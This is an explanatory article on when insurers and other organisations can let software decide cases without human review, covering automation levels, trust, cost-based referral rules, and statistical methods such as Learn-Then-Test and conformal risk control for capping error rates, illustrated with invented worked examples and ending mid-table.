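# When AI systems should decide without human review: trust, error and automation in insurance and other critical decisions

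## What it means to let a system decide without human review

An automated decision takes effect before any person has examined the case. Insurers make such decisions when their software pays a claim, prices a policy or refuses to cover a treatment without anyone opening the file first. Some hospitals, transport operators and benefit agencies use software in the same way. The alternative is human review, in which a person examines the case and can change the outcome before it takes effect. Choosing between them is awkward because everyone involved knows that the software sometimes makes mistakes.

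Mark Breading, a partner at the insurance consultancy Strategy Meets Action, told insurers in 2017 that people will have to hand control to machines they know can be unreliable. In *The AI Paradox*, written for Insurance Thought Leadership and also run by PropertyCasualty360 that October, he gave examples from office life, including scheduling bots that needed a string of emails to arrange one meeting and a voice assistant that kept turning "insurtech" into "I'm sure Texas". His argument doesn't depend on these dated examples. He called such errors harmless and easily fixed, and contrasted them with errors in software that controls costly machinery, medical devices or moving vehicles.

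Some insurance decisions are easier to reverse than others. An insurer that pays twice for the same windshield can ask for the money back. A patient whose insurer refuses to cover an operation may go without it, and a later payment does not undo the delay.

Software that makes some errors may still be fit to decide alone, because the people who would otherwise decide also make errors. In prior authorization, for example, a doctor must get an insurer's approval before a treatment if the insurer is to pay for it. Healthcare Economist (2026), citing work by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, reports that the outcome can depend on the individual reviewer's discretion, even within a single health plan. If two reviewers would decide the same request differently and the plan's terms allow only one answer, one of them is wrong, though this does not show how often reviewers err. Many insurers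 also do not document how accurate their models are, according to Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision Making*. The Stanford researchers also mention a fear that cheaper reviews will expand a process that already produced wrongful refusals. If insurers responded to the lower cost by reviewing more treatments, software as accurate as human reviewers could still cause more harm in total.

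The errors are also of two kinds, wrongful denials and wrongful approvals. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of each there are. If a system is right 95% of the time, its errors might all be wrongful denials, which harm patients, or all wrongful approvals, which cost the insurer money. The harm each error does, compared with the cost of a review, matters more than the number of errors.

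### The software

Several kinds of software make or shape these decisions. A fixed rule, such as "pay any windshield claim under $500 if the policy is in force," applies conditions that a person wrote in advance. A predictive model learns from past cases to estimate something about a new one, such as the probability of fraud. A language model produces text in response to text, so it can summarize a doctor's notes or draft a refusal. An agent is software that carries out steps in other systems, such as requesting a missing record or issuing a payment. Today, agents are usually built around a language model.

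An automated system can refuse claims without using AI. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health-policy research organization KFF, describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused an administrator of employers' health plans of denying claims in bulk through an automated process, without judging each patient's medical need. KFF notes that the allegations did not necessarily involve AI. The case ended in a settlement and a compensation fund.

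Counts of insurers that "use AI" don't measure how many let a system decide without human review. In the winter of 2024–25, 16 US states surveyed 93 health insurers, and 84% reported using AI, according to NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a staff report from the state regulators' national association. The survey's definition of AI includes generalized linear models, a standard statistical technique, but excludes scorecards that assign customers to outcomes using fixed point values. An insurer could truthfully answer "no" even if it refuses claims automatically, or "yes" even if a person decides every claim.

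### A car claim and a request for a scan

Suppose a driver dents a door and sends her insurer photographs through its app. Software can use a fixed rule to check that the policy was in force and covers the damage. It then looks for fraud and estimates the repair cost. *Taking control* (2019), a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Surrey, describes software that searches large databases for identical claims and uses images and past records to estimate repair costs. A suspicious match might serve as advice to an investigator, or it might trigger a referral, in which the system passes the case to a person instead of deciding it. Research papers call this deferral, abstention or rejection. If nothing looks wrong, the system can pay at once or propose a sum for a claims adjuster to confirm. If the driver disputes an automatic offer, her complaint may be the first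 time an employee opens the file.

A request for prior authorization involves more steps. Suppose a doctor orders a scan for a patient with back pain. The doctor's office must check whether the patient's plan requires authorization for it, and plans differ widely. Healthcare Economist reports that more than 5,000 procedure codes require authorization from at least one of four major US insurers, but only 3% of those codes require it from all four. Software can check the plan's requirements on its own. The office then submits the request with the medical records, perhaps with help from AI that wrote up the consultation. The insurer has 72 hours to respond to an urgent request and seven days for any other.

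The insurer's software can extract the relevant facts from the records and compare them with the plan's criteria for medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needs the treatment. Formally, the result is only advice, but it can still settle the case if the software's summary omits physiotherapy the patient has already tried and the reviewer reads only the summary.

Insurers use AI much more for approvals than for denials. Of the 76 companies in the NAIC survey that sold individual medical insurance, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval, and 29 of those had it in production. For denial, the figures were 9 and 4. These counts are rough, since only 18 companies said elsewhere in the survey that they had AI for prior authorization in production, but the gap between approval and denial is much wider than that discrepancy. One insurer described a model meant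 to approve requests automatically or send them to ordinary human review, and never to deny them. Such a model can wrongly approve requests, but human reviewers make any wrongful denials. KFF reports that many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review denials involving clinical questions.

A patient whose request is denied can ask the insurer to reconsider, which is called an internal appeal. Patients with private US coverage can also appeal to an external reviewer independent of the plan. Some AI tools draft appeal letters from the patient's records and the plan's documents. The overturn rate is the share of appealed denials that are reversed. It excludes denials that nobody contested and wrongful approvals, which nobody appeals. Even when a scan was approved, the insurer conducts a claims review afterward to decide whether to pay and how much, and software can advise,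 decide or refer at this stage too.

### Four arrangements

Software and people can divide the work in these two files in four ways. Under *advice*, the system supplies information or a recommendation and a person decides. Under *confirmation*, the system decides and a person must approve the decision before it takes effect. Under *automation with referral*, the system decides the clear cases alone and refers the rest to a person. Under *audit afterwards*, the system decides everything and people check some or all of its decisions after they take effect. Practice varies within a single line of business. In a survey of 161 life insurers, some used AI to augment a process and others to automate tasks fully, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested*.

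Confirming a system's decision counts as human review only if the person examines the case. If a doctor signs a batch of refusals without opening them, the refusals are still effectively automated. Even a doctor who opens them may accept the software's answer too readily, which psychologists call automation bias.

Two numbers describe a system that decides some cases alone and refers the rest to people. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests, and its software decides 6,000 and refers 4,000. The automation rate, the share of cases the system decides alone, is 60%. If 120 of those 6,000 decisions are wrong, the selective error rate, the share of the system's own decisions that are wrong, is 2%. The software might do far worse on the other 4,000, but this wouldn't affect the selective error rate because people decide those cases. An insurer can usually lower the selective error rate by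 referring more of the doubtful cases, which gives reviewers more work.

Engineers had drawn finer distinctions decades earlier. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater machines in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and their work led to a widely used scale of ten levels of automation. The table follows the version in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and adds the arrangement that each level corresponds to.

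| Level | What the system does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advice |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | Confirmation |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes within a limited time | Between confirmation and audit afterwards |
| 7 | Acts, then informs a person | Audit afterwards |
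| 8 | Acts, and informs a person who asks | Audit afterwards |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if its own criteria call for it | Audit afterwards |
| 10 | Acts with no human involvement | Audit afterwards, if anyone audits |

Automation with referral has no row in the table because it handles clear requests at level 7 or higher and doubtful ones at level 4 or lower. At level 6, the decision is automated unless somebody opens the file in time.

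A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) asked which functions to automate as well as how far to automate them. Gathering information, analyzing it, choosing and acting can each be automated to a different level, so an insurer may extract medical records with no human involvement and still leave every refusal to a doctor. They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a reviewer who used to see every request and now sees only referrals no longer handles the easy cases.

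The FAA chapter limits automation according to a task's uncertainty and risk. The agency accepts high levels of automation for tasks with little of either, but where they are greater, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4. Applied to insurance, this rule would plausibly allow automatic payment for small repairs and forbid automatic refusal of surgery. It gives less guidance on a task such as approving scans, where routine and risky requests arrive in the same queue and the insurer has to tell them apart before it knows which level applies. The rule also assumes that the person who receives the suggestion will judge it well.

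### Calibration and trust

To separate clear cases from doubtful ones, a system needs a reliable measure of confidence. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its predictions are correct, so that about nine in ten of the cases it scores at 90% turn out as predicted. Such a model still makes mistakes, and an insurer that automatically approved 1,000 requests, each scored as 90% likely to meet the plan's criteria, should expect about 100 wrongful approvals. Calibration lets the insurer estimate that number in advance and decide whether to accept it.

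Whether people trust a system is a separate question from whether it decides without review. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people work with machines, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behavior of acting on what the system produces. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, and Lee and See list workload and lack of time among the other factors. A claims handler with 200 files to process in one afternoon may accept recommendations that she doubts.

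They argue that trust should match what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as in a set of paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefit. An insurer can make both mistakes at once if its staff let weak denials through without review but recheck simple approvals that the software handles better than they do.

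Lee and See also want trust to match a system's reliability for each function and at each moment, not only on average. Software that judges requests for scans well may judge requests for psychiatric care badly, so a manager who trusts it equally on both will trust it too much on psychiatric care and too little on scans. Time matters because of drift, a change in the cases or the rules after testing that makes the tested error rate out of date. For example, an insurer that rewrites its criteria in March can no longer rely on a test from January.

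According to Lee and See, trust is based on information about a system's performance (its record), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). Purpose is a problem in insurance because insurers and patients want different things. By Lee and See's definition, a model that reliably cut spending could deserve the insurer's trust but not the patient's. A pilot who trusts a faulty autopilot is aboard the aircraft and shares the risk, but when an insurer relies on its claims software, the patient bears the consequences of a wrongful denial, usually without having chosen the software or seen its record.

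## When an automatic decision costs less than a reviewed one

Human review prevents only some of the errors that software makes. It is worth paying for when the errors it prevents would have cost more than the review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a formula for this comparison. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the formula fits any decision that a person could check first.

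Suppose the software's decision on a case has a probability m of being wrong, and an error costs L. Without review, the expected loss (the probability of an error multiplied by its cost) is m × L. With review, somebody pays the cost of the review, c, and a probability of error, h, remains, so the expected cost is c + h × L. The automatic decision is cheaper when

(m − h) × L < c

Review lowers the error rate by m − h. Dividing c by m − h gives the break-even loss, which is how much an error must cost for both options to cost the same. If an error would cost less than that, the software should decide alone.

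### An invented example

A hypothetical insurer's software is wrong in 2% of cases. Human review lowers the error rate to 1% and costs $40 per case. Preventing one error therefore takes 100 reviews on average and costs $4,000, so automatic decisions cost less overall if the average error costs the insurer less than $4,000.

Paying a $600 repair claim automatically costs less than reviewing it first. Without review, the expected loss is 2% of $600, or $12. With review, it is $46, which includes $40 for the reviewer and $6 for the errors that remain. But suppose wrongly refusing to cover medical treatment costs the patient $20,000, counting harm to health as well as money. An automatic denial then has an expected cost of $400 and a reviewed one $240, so a person should examine it first.

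If the reviewers are less careful and catch only a tenth of the software's errors, the error rate after review is 1.8%, and the insurer has to pay for 500 reviews to prevent one error. The break-even loss rises to $20,000. The wrongful denial still costs $20,000, so review no longer saves money.

| Decision | Automatic | Reviewed, half of errors caught | Reviewed, a tenth of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
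| Pay a $600 claim | $12 | $46 | $50.80 |
| Deny care, $20,000 loss if wrong | $400 | $240 | $400 |

High stakes therefore justify a review only if the reviewer is good at finding errors, and controlled experiments show that many reviewers are not.

Reviewers can also turn correct decisions into wrong ones. Lonkar wants evaluations to count these cases separately from the errors reviewers catch and the errors they miss. If the invented insurer's reviewers catch half of the software's errors but wrongly reverse 1% of its correct decisions, the error rate after review is 1.98%. Assuming the reviewers' errors cost as much as the software's, the break-even loss is $200,000.

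An insurer should consider buying a better review before it drops a weak one. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that choose among several experts and suggests that the cost of using each could combine a weighted error with a fixed fee. Suppose a specialist charges $150 and leaves an error rate of 0.2%. The expected cost for the $20,000 denial is then $190, which is lower than with the $40 reviewer or with no review.

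Reviewers help most when they have information that the software lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compares software alone, a person alone and a person assisted by software. In this theoretical model, a person who combined both sets of information perfectly would always improve on the software. Real people may count the same evidence twice because they forget that the software's answer rests on the records they have just read. When the two sets of information overlap heavily, the software does best alone as soon as it is more capable than the person. When they overlap less, it must be more capable by a wider margin, because its assistance still improves the person's decisions. The overlap is almost complete if a reviewer reads only the software's summary of a patient's file, and smaller if the reviewer telephones the patient's doctor.

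### Chow's reject rule

The formula is a version of a rule from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for when a pattern-recognition machine should reject a case, meaning decline to answer. In the simplest version of the rule, a correct answer costs 0, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs a fixed amount in between. The machine should reject a case when the probability that its best answer is wrong is at least the cost of rejection.

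*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example of a yes/no question with a rejection cost of 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and rejects the case (gives no answer) if it is in between. A probability of 88% leads to the same answer as 96%, so the machine only has to determine which side of each threshold a case is on.

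*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) lets an insurer apply the rule to sums of money. It relates the threshold to the extra cost of a referral over a correct answer, divided by the extra cost of an error over a correct answer. For the invented insurer with the better reviewers, referring the denial costs $240 and an error costs $20,000, so the threshold is 1.2%. For the repair claim, it is $46 divided by $600, or about 7.7%. The software should therefore be at least 98.8% sure before it denies the treatment without review, but about 92.3% is enough for paying the claim. Lonkar likewise concludes that no single confidence threshold suits decisions with different consequences.

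These thresholds apply if reviewers get the error rate down to 1%, however doubtful the case. If reviewers instead catch half of the software's errors, the threshold for the denial falls to 0.4%. An insurer that knows only its reviewers' average error rate can't tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

The software's 2% error rate is also an average. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 such denials, and the software has a 0.25% chance of being wrong on each of 8,000 easy ones and a 9% chance on each of 2,000 doubtful ones. It will make about 200 errors, or 2%. If reviewers catch half the errors in each group, a $40 review prevents an expected loss of $25 in the easy group and $900 in the doubtful group. Full automation costs $4 million, reviewing everything costs $2.4 million, and reviewing only the doubtful 2,000 costs $2.28 million.

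Each further referral brings less benefit, because a well-designed system refers its most doubtful cases first. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) traces this pattern to Chow's work, in which the threshold measures how much error the next referral removes. The next 100 cases to be referred would contain about ten errors at a threshold of 10% and about one at 1%.

All of this depends on the software's probabilities being right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* treats exact knowledge of them as impossible in practice. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates are wrong, and a separate threshold for each class of answer can do better. An insurer could set one threshold for approvals and another for denials, basing each on tests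 against past cases. Such tests can also support a statistical guarantee.

### Comparing people and software case by case

Under Chow's rule with a fixed cost of rejection, referral depends only on how uncertain the software is. But a case that is hard for the software may also be hard for the reviewer, and then referring it gains little. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) argues for comparing human and machine error on each case. Comparing average error only helps decide whether to automate every case or none.

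The planner starts with a fixed budget of human effort, which could be working time or the number of doctors who look at a case. Every case goes either to the software alone or to people. The planner looks for the division of cases that gives the fewest expected errors in total, from software and people combined, without exceeding the budget. If each case that goes to people gets equal effort, the planner can rank cases by a triage score, which is the expected human error minus the expected software error. The software takes the cases with the highest scores.

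Raghu and colleagues tested dividing cases between doctors and software, using photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to decide whether a patient had diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, at a stage that needs a specialist. They treated the grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion as correct. Doctors working individually were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the software about 4%. But doctors were less likely than the software to be wrong on about 5% of the images, and the best division of images between them reduced the error rate to roughly 3.5%.

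Part of this gain came from giving doctors the images that the software handled badly, and the rest came from the time that automation saved, which let more doctors look at each remaining image. Raghu and colleagues had trained two more neural networks to predict where doctors would disagree and where the software would be wrong. Ranking the images by the true error rates, which no hospital would know in advance, worked much better than ranking them by these predictions. They concluded that better predictions of who will be wrong might help more than further small improvements in diagnosis.

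A planner might object to a software error more than to a doctor's error, perhaps because software errors are harder to find and correct. Raghu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying software errors by a weight. Even a large weight need not rule out automation, because it adds nothing on images where the software makes no errors. Ranking by predicted error picked out 44% of the images on which the software made no errors, and even ranking by the software's own uncertainty picked out 35%. However, finding no errors in one test set does not prove that none will occur in use.

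Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this kind of division in an online experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and showed them the language model GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and the model alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Despite these similar averages, there were large differences depending on the model's estimate. When it put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the model.

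Agarwal and colleagues therefore predicted that automating the confident cases and referring the rest would raise accuracy to 75.1%. In a second experiment they tested five designs, including this one, and each result was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. An earlier study of radiologists, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), also supported giving each case either to a person or to AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance.

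The benefit of referring cases to people can shrink as software improves. In a 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The best design still referred a substantial share of statements but was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Their measure leaves out the cost of people's time, so an organization that pays its reviewers would have reason to refer fewer. But the participants were members of the public checking facts, and a doctor with access to a patient's full records might improve accuracy more.

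### Delay and limited reviewer time

The invented insurer's $40 price assumes a reviewer is available. When all reviewers are busy, each referral makes other cases wait. Lykouris and Weng modeled this problem for social media posts in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024), and expected their results to apply to other work with few reviewers. Under their rule, the system refers a post only if the loss a review could avoid outweighs the delay it would cause. The system estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

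The threshold for referring a case to a reviewer therefore changes with the length of the queue. A fixed threshold refers too many cases when reviewers are busy and too few when they have time. Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer is always right, so an insurer using their rule would have to count only the errors its own reviewers are likely to catch.

Suppose the invented insurer has 2,000 doubtful denials and enough staff to review only 500. Each review would prevent an expected loss of $900. Reviewing one denial now costs $40 plus the $900 that another patient can expect to lose because their denial goes unreviewed. The insurer should hire more reviewers if it can find them for close to $40 a review. Until then, it should review the denials where a reviewer can prevent the largest loss, which are not always the ones where the software is least sure.

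Delay also harms the person waiting. If a reviewer takes three days to approve a scan that the software would have approved immediately, the patient has waited three days for nothing. An insurer that counts only its reviewers' wages as the cost of review leaves out this harm.

Lonkar brings errors, review costs and staff limits together in an objective for a whole document workflow. The organization chooses a confidence threshold t. Documents that score at least t go through automatically, and a person reviews the rest. The best threshold minimizes

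J(t) = E[A × (loss from errors) + R × (loss remaining after review + λ × cost of review)]

Here E is the average over all documents. A is 1 for a document handled automatically and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 for a reviewed document and 0 otherwise. The weight λ is how much the organization cares about review effort compared with the remaining errors.

Lonkar then adds limits on the threshold. The share of documents going to review can't exceed what the staff can handle, and the error rate for each critical kind of fact must stay below a maximum chosen beforehand. An average error rate could hide a serious error. For example, software may copy nearly every character correctly but record a payroll payment of 480,000 rupees as money received. In insurance, excellent results on windshield claims should not make up for wrongful refusals of surgery.

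These limits can conflict. A strict limit on errors raises the threshold and sends more documents to review, which may be more than a small staff can handle. If no threshold satisfies every limit, Lonkar's rule says the system does not qualify to process documents alone, and the organization must not loosen the threshold after seeing the test errors. The objective is theoretical, and Lonkar did not test it on real documents or measure reviewers' performance, so it is unclear how often a real organization would find a threshold that works.

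### Losses that cannot be undone

The loss from an error, L, depends on how much of the error the insurer can reverse. If it recovers an average of half of each mistaken $600 payment, the loss is $300 plus the cost of recovering the other half. The loss from a wrongful denial has to include any lasting harm to the patient as well as the price of the treatment.

Lasting harm is hard to express in dollars. Lonkar recommends reporting classes of severity when there isn't good evidence for a money estimate. The break-even formula may still give a clear answer, because the insurer only has to judge whether the loss is above or below the break-even point. If reviewers catch half the errors, any wrongful denial that does more than $4,000 of harm justifies a review, so the insurer doesn't have to decide whether the harm is $20,000 or $2 million. If reviewers catch a tenth of the errors, the break-even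 point is $20,000, and the insurer does have to decide.

Expected loss also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $1,000. This may suit an insurer, which can spread its losses over many thousands of cases, but it is a poor measure for a patient. A society that cares about ruinous losses has reason to require review at a lower break-even point than the formula gives.

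### Losses borne by someone else

The formula works only if L includes everybody's losses. Raghu and colleagues wrote theirs for a social planner, who counts errors no matter whom they hurt. An insurer has different incentives because it pays the $40 for a review, while the patient bears most of the loss from a wrongful denial.

Suppose the invented insurer expects a wrongful denial to cost it $1,000 on average in appeals, complaints and penalties. Its better reviewers, who lower the error rate from 2% to 1%, save it only $10 per case. It will automate the denial to avoid paying $40 for a review, although the review would have prevented $200 of expected harm to the patient. If few patients appeal, the insurer may even profit from the error, since it keeps money it owed. In that case, only changing who pays for the error would make review worthwhile for the insurer, however accurate the software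 or skilled the reviewers.

Insurers can also have an incentive to review too much. When the software would approve a treatment, review protects the insurer from a wrongful approval but makes the patient wait. An insurer that ignores the effects on patients will tend to review too many approvals and too few denials.

### One fault repeated across many cases

The formula treats each case separately, so it doesn't account for software repeating the same mistake across many cases. If the invented insurer's software makes unrelated errors on 2% of 10,000 denials, about 200 patients will each lose $20,000, for a total of $4 million. Now suppose there is instead a 2% chance that someone has entered a coverage rule wrongly, making every denial wrong. The expected loss is still $4 million, so the formula gives the same answer, but there is now a 2% chance that 10,000 patients will lose $200 million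 between them. Human reviewers can also share a mistake, particularly if they follow the same faulty guidance, but several people working separately are less likely to make it on every file.

A fault that repeats across many cases is also easier to find. Suppose a fault makes 5% of denials wrong, and the insurer sends 100 randomly chosen denials to review at a cost of $4,000. Reviewers have a 92% chance of finding at least one of the wrong denials if they catch half the errors they see, and a 39% chance if they catch a tenth. They would still have to recognize that the error came from a software fault rather than a one-off mistake. If they did, the insurer could correct the software before it affected later patients, a benefit that the formula for a single case omits.

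Lykouris and Weng model a similar benefit. Their system learns the right answer only for posts that a person has reviewed, so its mistakes on the others go undetected. The system therefore sends some posts to a reviewer mainly to learn from them. An insurer has the same reason to review a random sample of its denials, including some that the formula would leave to the software.

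## How to keep the error rate among automated cases below a limit

An insurer may want a firm limit on the share of its software's unreviewed decisions that are wrong, such as 2%. Software that exceeds this limit when it decides every case may still meet it if it decides only the clearer ones. Researchers call this approach selective prediction.

### Choosing a threshold

The insurer sets a confidence threshold, and the software decides every case that scores at or above it and refers the rest. To compare thresholds, the insurer runs the software on held-out cases, which are past cases with known right answers that were not used to build the software.

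*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) gives formal definitions of the two quantities to measure. If every error counts the same, then for a case X with score g(X) and a threshold t,

automation rate = P(g(X) ≥ t)

selective error rate = P(answer is wrong | g(X) ≥ t)

The second line is the probability of a wrong answer given that the case passed the threshold. Suppose an insurer tests its software on 10,000 held-out requests for prior authorization and gets these invented results:

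| Threshold (score out of 100) | Requests decided by software | Automation rate | Wrong decisions | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100% | 600 | 6.0% |
| 80 | 8,000 | 80% | 280 | 3.5% |
| 90 | 6,000 | 60% | 120 | 2.0% |
| 95 | 4,000 | 40% | 40 | 1.0% |
| 99 | 1,000 | 10% | 12 | 1.2% |

In these results, the selective error rate mostly rises with the automation rate, as the software takes on more doubtful requests. But at the lowest automation rates, the error rate rises slightly as automation falls. The 3,000 requests that scored between 95 and 99 had an error rate of only 0.9%, so referring them raises the rate among the requests that remain.

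An insurer could meet almost any error limit by automating almost nothing. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore sets a minimum automation rate as well as a maximum error rate. If no threshold satisfies both, the method returns "infeasible" instead of the threshold that comes closest. People still decide the referred cases, and clinicians may judge a case differently because they know the software referred it to them instead of deciding it.

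### Testing a threshold on held-out cases

In the table, a threshold of 90 exactly meets a 2% limit. But another 10,000 requests might have produced 130 errors instead of 120. The insurer has also tried several thresholds, and each additional one increases the chance that some threshold appears to meet the limit by luck.

A procedure called Learn-Then-Test allows for both problems. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, start with an error limit α and an acceptable chance of failure δ, both fixed before the test. The procedure then finds a threshold λ̂ for which

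P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Here R(λ̂) is the true selective error rate at that threshold. The insurer could learn it exactly only by checking every case it will ever receive. If α is 2% and δ is 5%, the test has at most a 5% chance of approving a threshold with a true error rate above 2%.

For each threshold, the insurer calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing so few errors among the requests that pass the threshold if the true error rate were at the limit. A low p-value is evidence that the true rate is below the limit. To allow for testing several thresholds, the insurer can divide δ by the number of thresholds and accept only those whose p-values are no higher than the result. A less demanding method is to test the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. Each p-value can then be as high as δ itself.

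For the invented insurer, the second method starts at a threshold of 99. If the true error rate were 2%, the software would make 12 or fewer errors in 1,000 requests about 4% of the time, so this threshold passes. At 95, the chance of 40 or fewer errors in 4,000 requests is below one in 100,000, so this threshold also passes. At 90, the software would make 120 or fewer errors in 6,000 requests about half the time, so this threshold fails and the test stops. It would have passed if the software had made no more than about 100 errors. The insurer can use a threshold of 95 and automate 40% of its requests.

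The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. A poor model passes at fewer thresholds, or at none. But the limit can still be broken, with a probability of up to δ. In one experiment on image recognition, Angelopoulos and colleagues set δ at 10% and repeated the test on 1,000 random divisions of the data. One version of the procedure broke its limits 10% of the time.

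The guarantee also assumes that the test cases and future cases are independent draws from the same population. This assumption fails if the population drifts, for example because the insurer takes on a large new employer after the test.

Conformal risk control is a simpler method with a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the expected loss on the next case:

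E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α

For the insurer, the loss L could be 1 if the software decides the next request wrongly, and 0 if it decides correctly or refers the request. With n test cases, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next case being an error. With 10,000 requests and α at 1%, the software may make up to 99 errors, so 95 is again the lowest threshold in the table that qualifies. The assumption is slightly weaker than before, because the test cases and the next case only have to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

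This guarantee is an average over all the test samples the insurer might have drawn, so the threshold from its one actual sample could allow more errors than the limit. The guarantee also limits errors as a share of all incoming requests, including those that people decide. A 1% limit on 10,000 requests allows about 100 errors, so if the software decided only 1,000 of the requests, one in ten of its decisions could be wrong. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) distinguishes this measure from the average risk per automated case. It recommends the first measure for an organization with a fixed budget for total harm, and the second for one that wants to automate only low-risk cases. The second matters more to a patient whose request went to the software.

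Conformal risk control cannot be applied directly to the selective error rate, because it requires a loss that never rises as the threshold rises. The selective error rate can rise, as the invented insurer's does from 1.0% to 1.2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise, their method can exceed its limit by almost any amount. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) raises a similar objection to a 2017 method by Geifman and El-Yaniv, which searched for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range and could fail to find one that met the limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) traces the guarantee to stability, which roughly means that one additional case hardly changes the result. A loss that never rises ensures stability, but other losses can also provide it.

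### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an insurer audits n automated decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean audit is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 cases without an error, the insurer can claim an error rate below about 1%. Stricter limits need far more cases, as the table shows for the $40 reviews in the earlier example.

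| Error rate to certify | Clean cases needed | Cost at $40 per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | $12,000 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | $120,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | $1.2 million |
| One in a million | About 3 million | $120 million |

A single error raises the number of cases needed to certify a 0.1% limit from about 3,000 to about 4,700, and a second raises it to about 6,300. Only cases that the software would decide alone count, so at an automation rate of 40%, the insurer needs about 7,500 incoming requests to get 3,000 of them. An insurer that automated 4,000 requests a month and audited every one would need more than 60 years to certify an error rate of one in a million.

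The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every error. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n, and showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes 6,000 audited cases with no errors found. If they notice a tenth, it takes 30,000. An insurer whose auditors miss many errors could therefore think its software is more accurate than it is.

### Confident errors

Errors that receive high scores still pass a threshold. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, studied this problem at the Singapore bank OCBC, where they wanted to approve details from financial documents without human review. They used 500 real invoices, 200 synthetic invoices and 200 advertising order forms, all from public datasets. Two vision-language models, which read images and answer in text, extracted fields such as dates, names and amounts. Only 52% to 64% of the extracted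 values were correct.

The models' output also included a confidence rating for each value. When Jin and colleagues used this rating as the score and set a 10% error limit, they could approve only 0.1% to 7.0% of fields automatically. Asking a model the same question five times and measuring how often its answers agreed worked even worse, because the model often repeated a wrong answer.

They then built a score mostly from other evidence, such as whether separate text-recognition software read the same characters, whether the value was in the usual place for documents with that layout, and whether the amounts on an invoice added up. The score also included whether the two models agreed. Another model combined this evidence into a probability, and Learn-Then-Test set the threshold. The table gives the percentage of fields approved automatically at each error limit.

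| Documents | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic invoices | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| Advertising order forms | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

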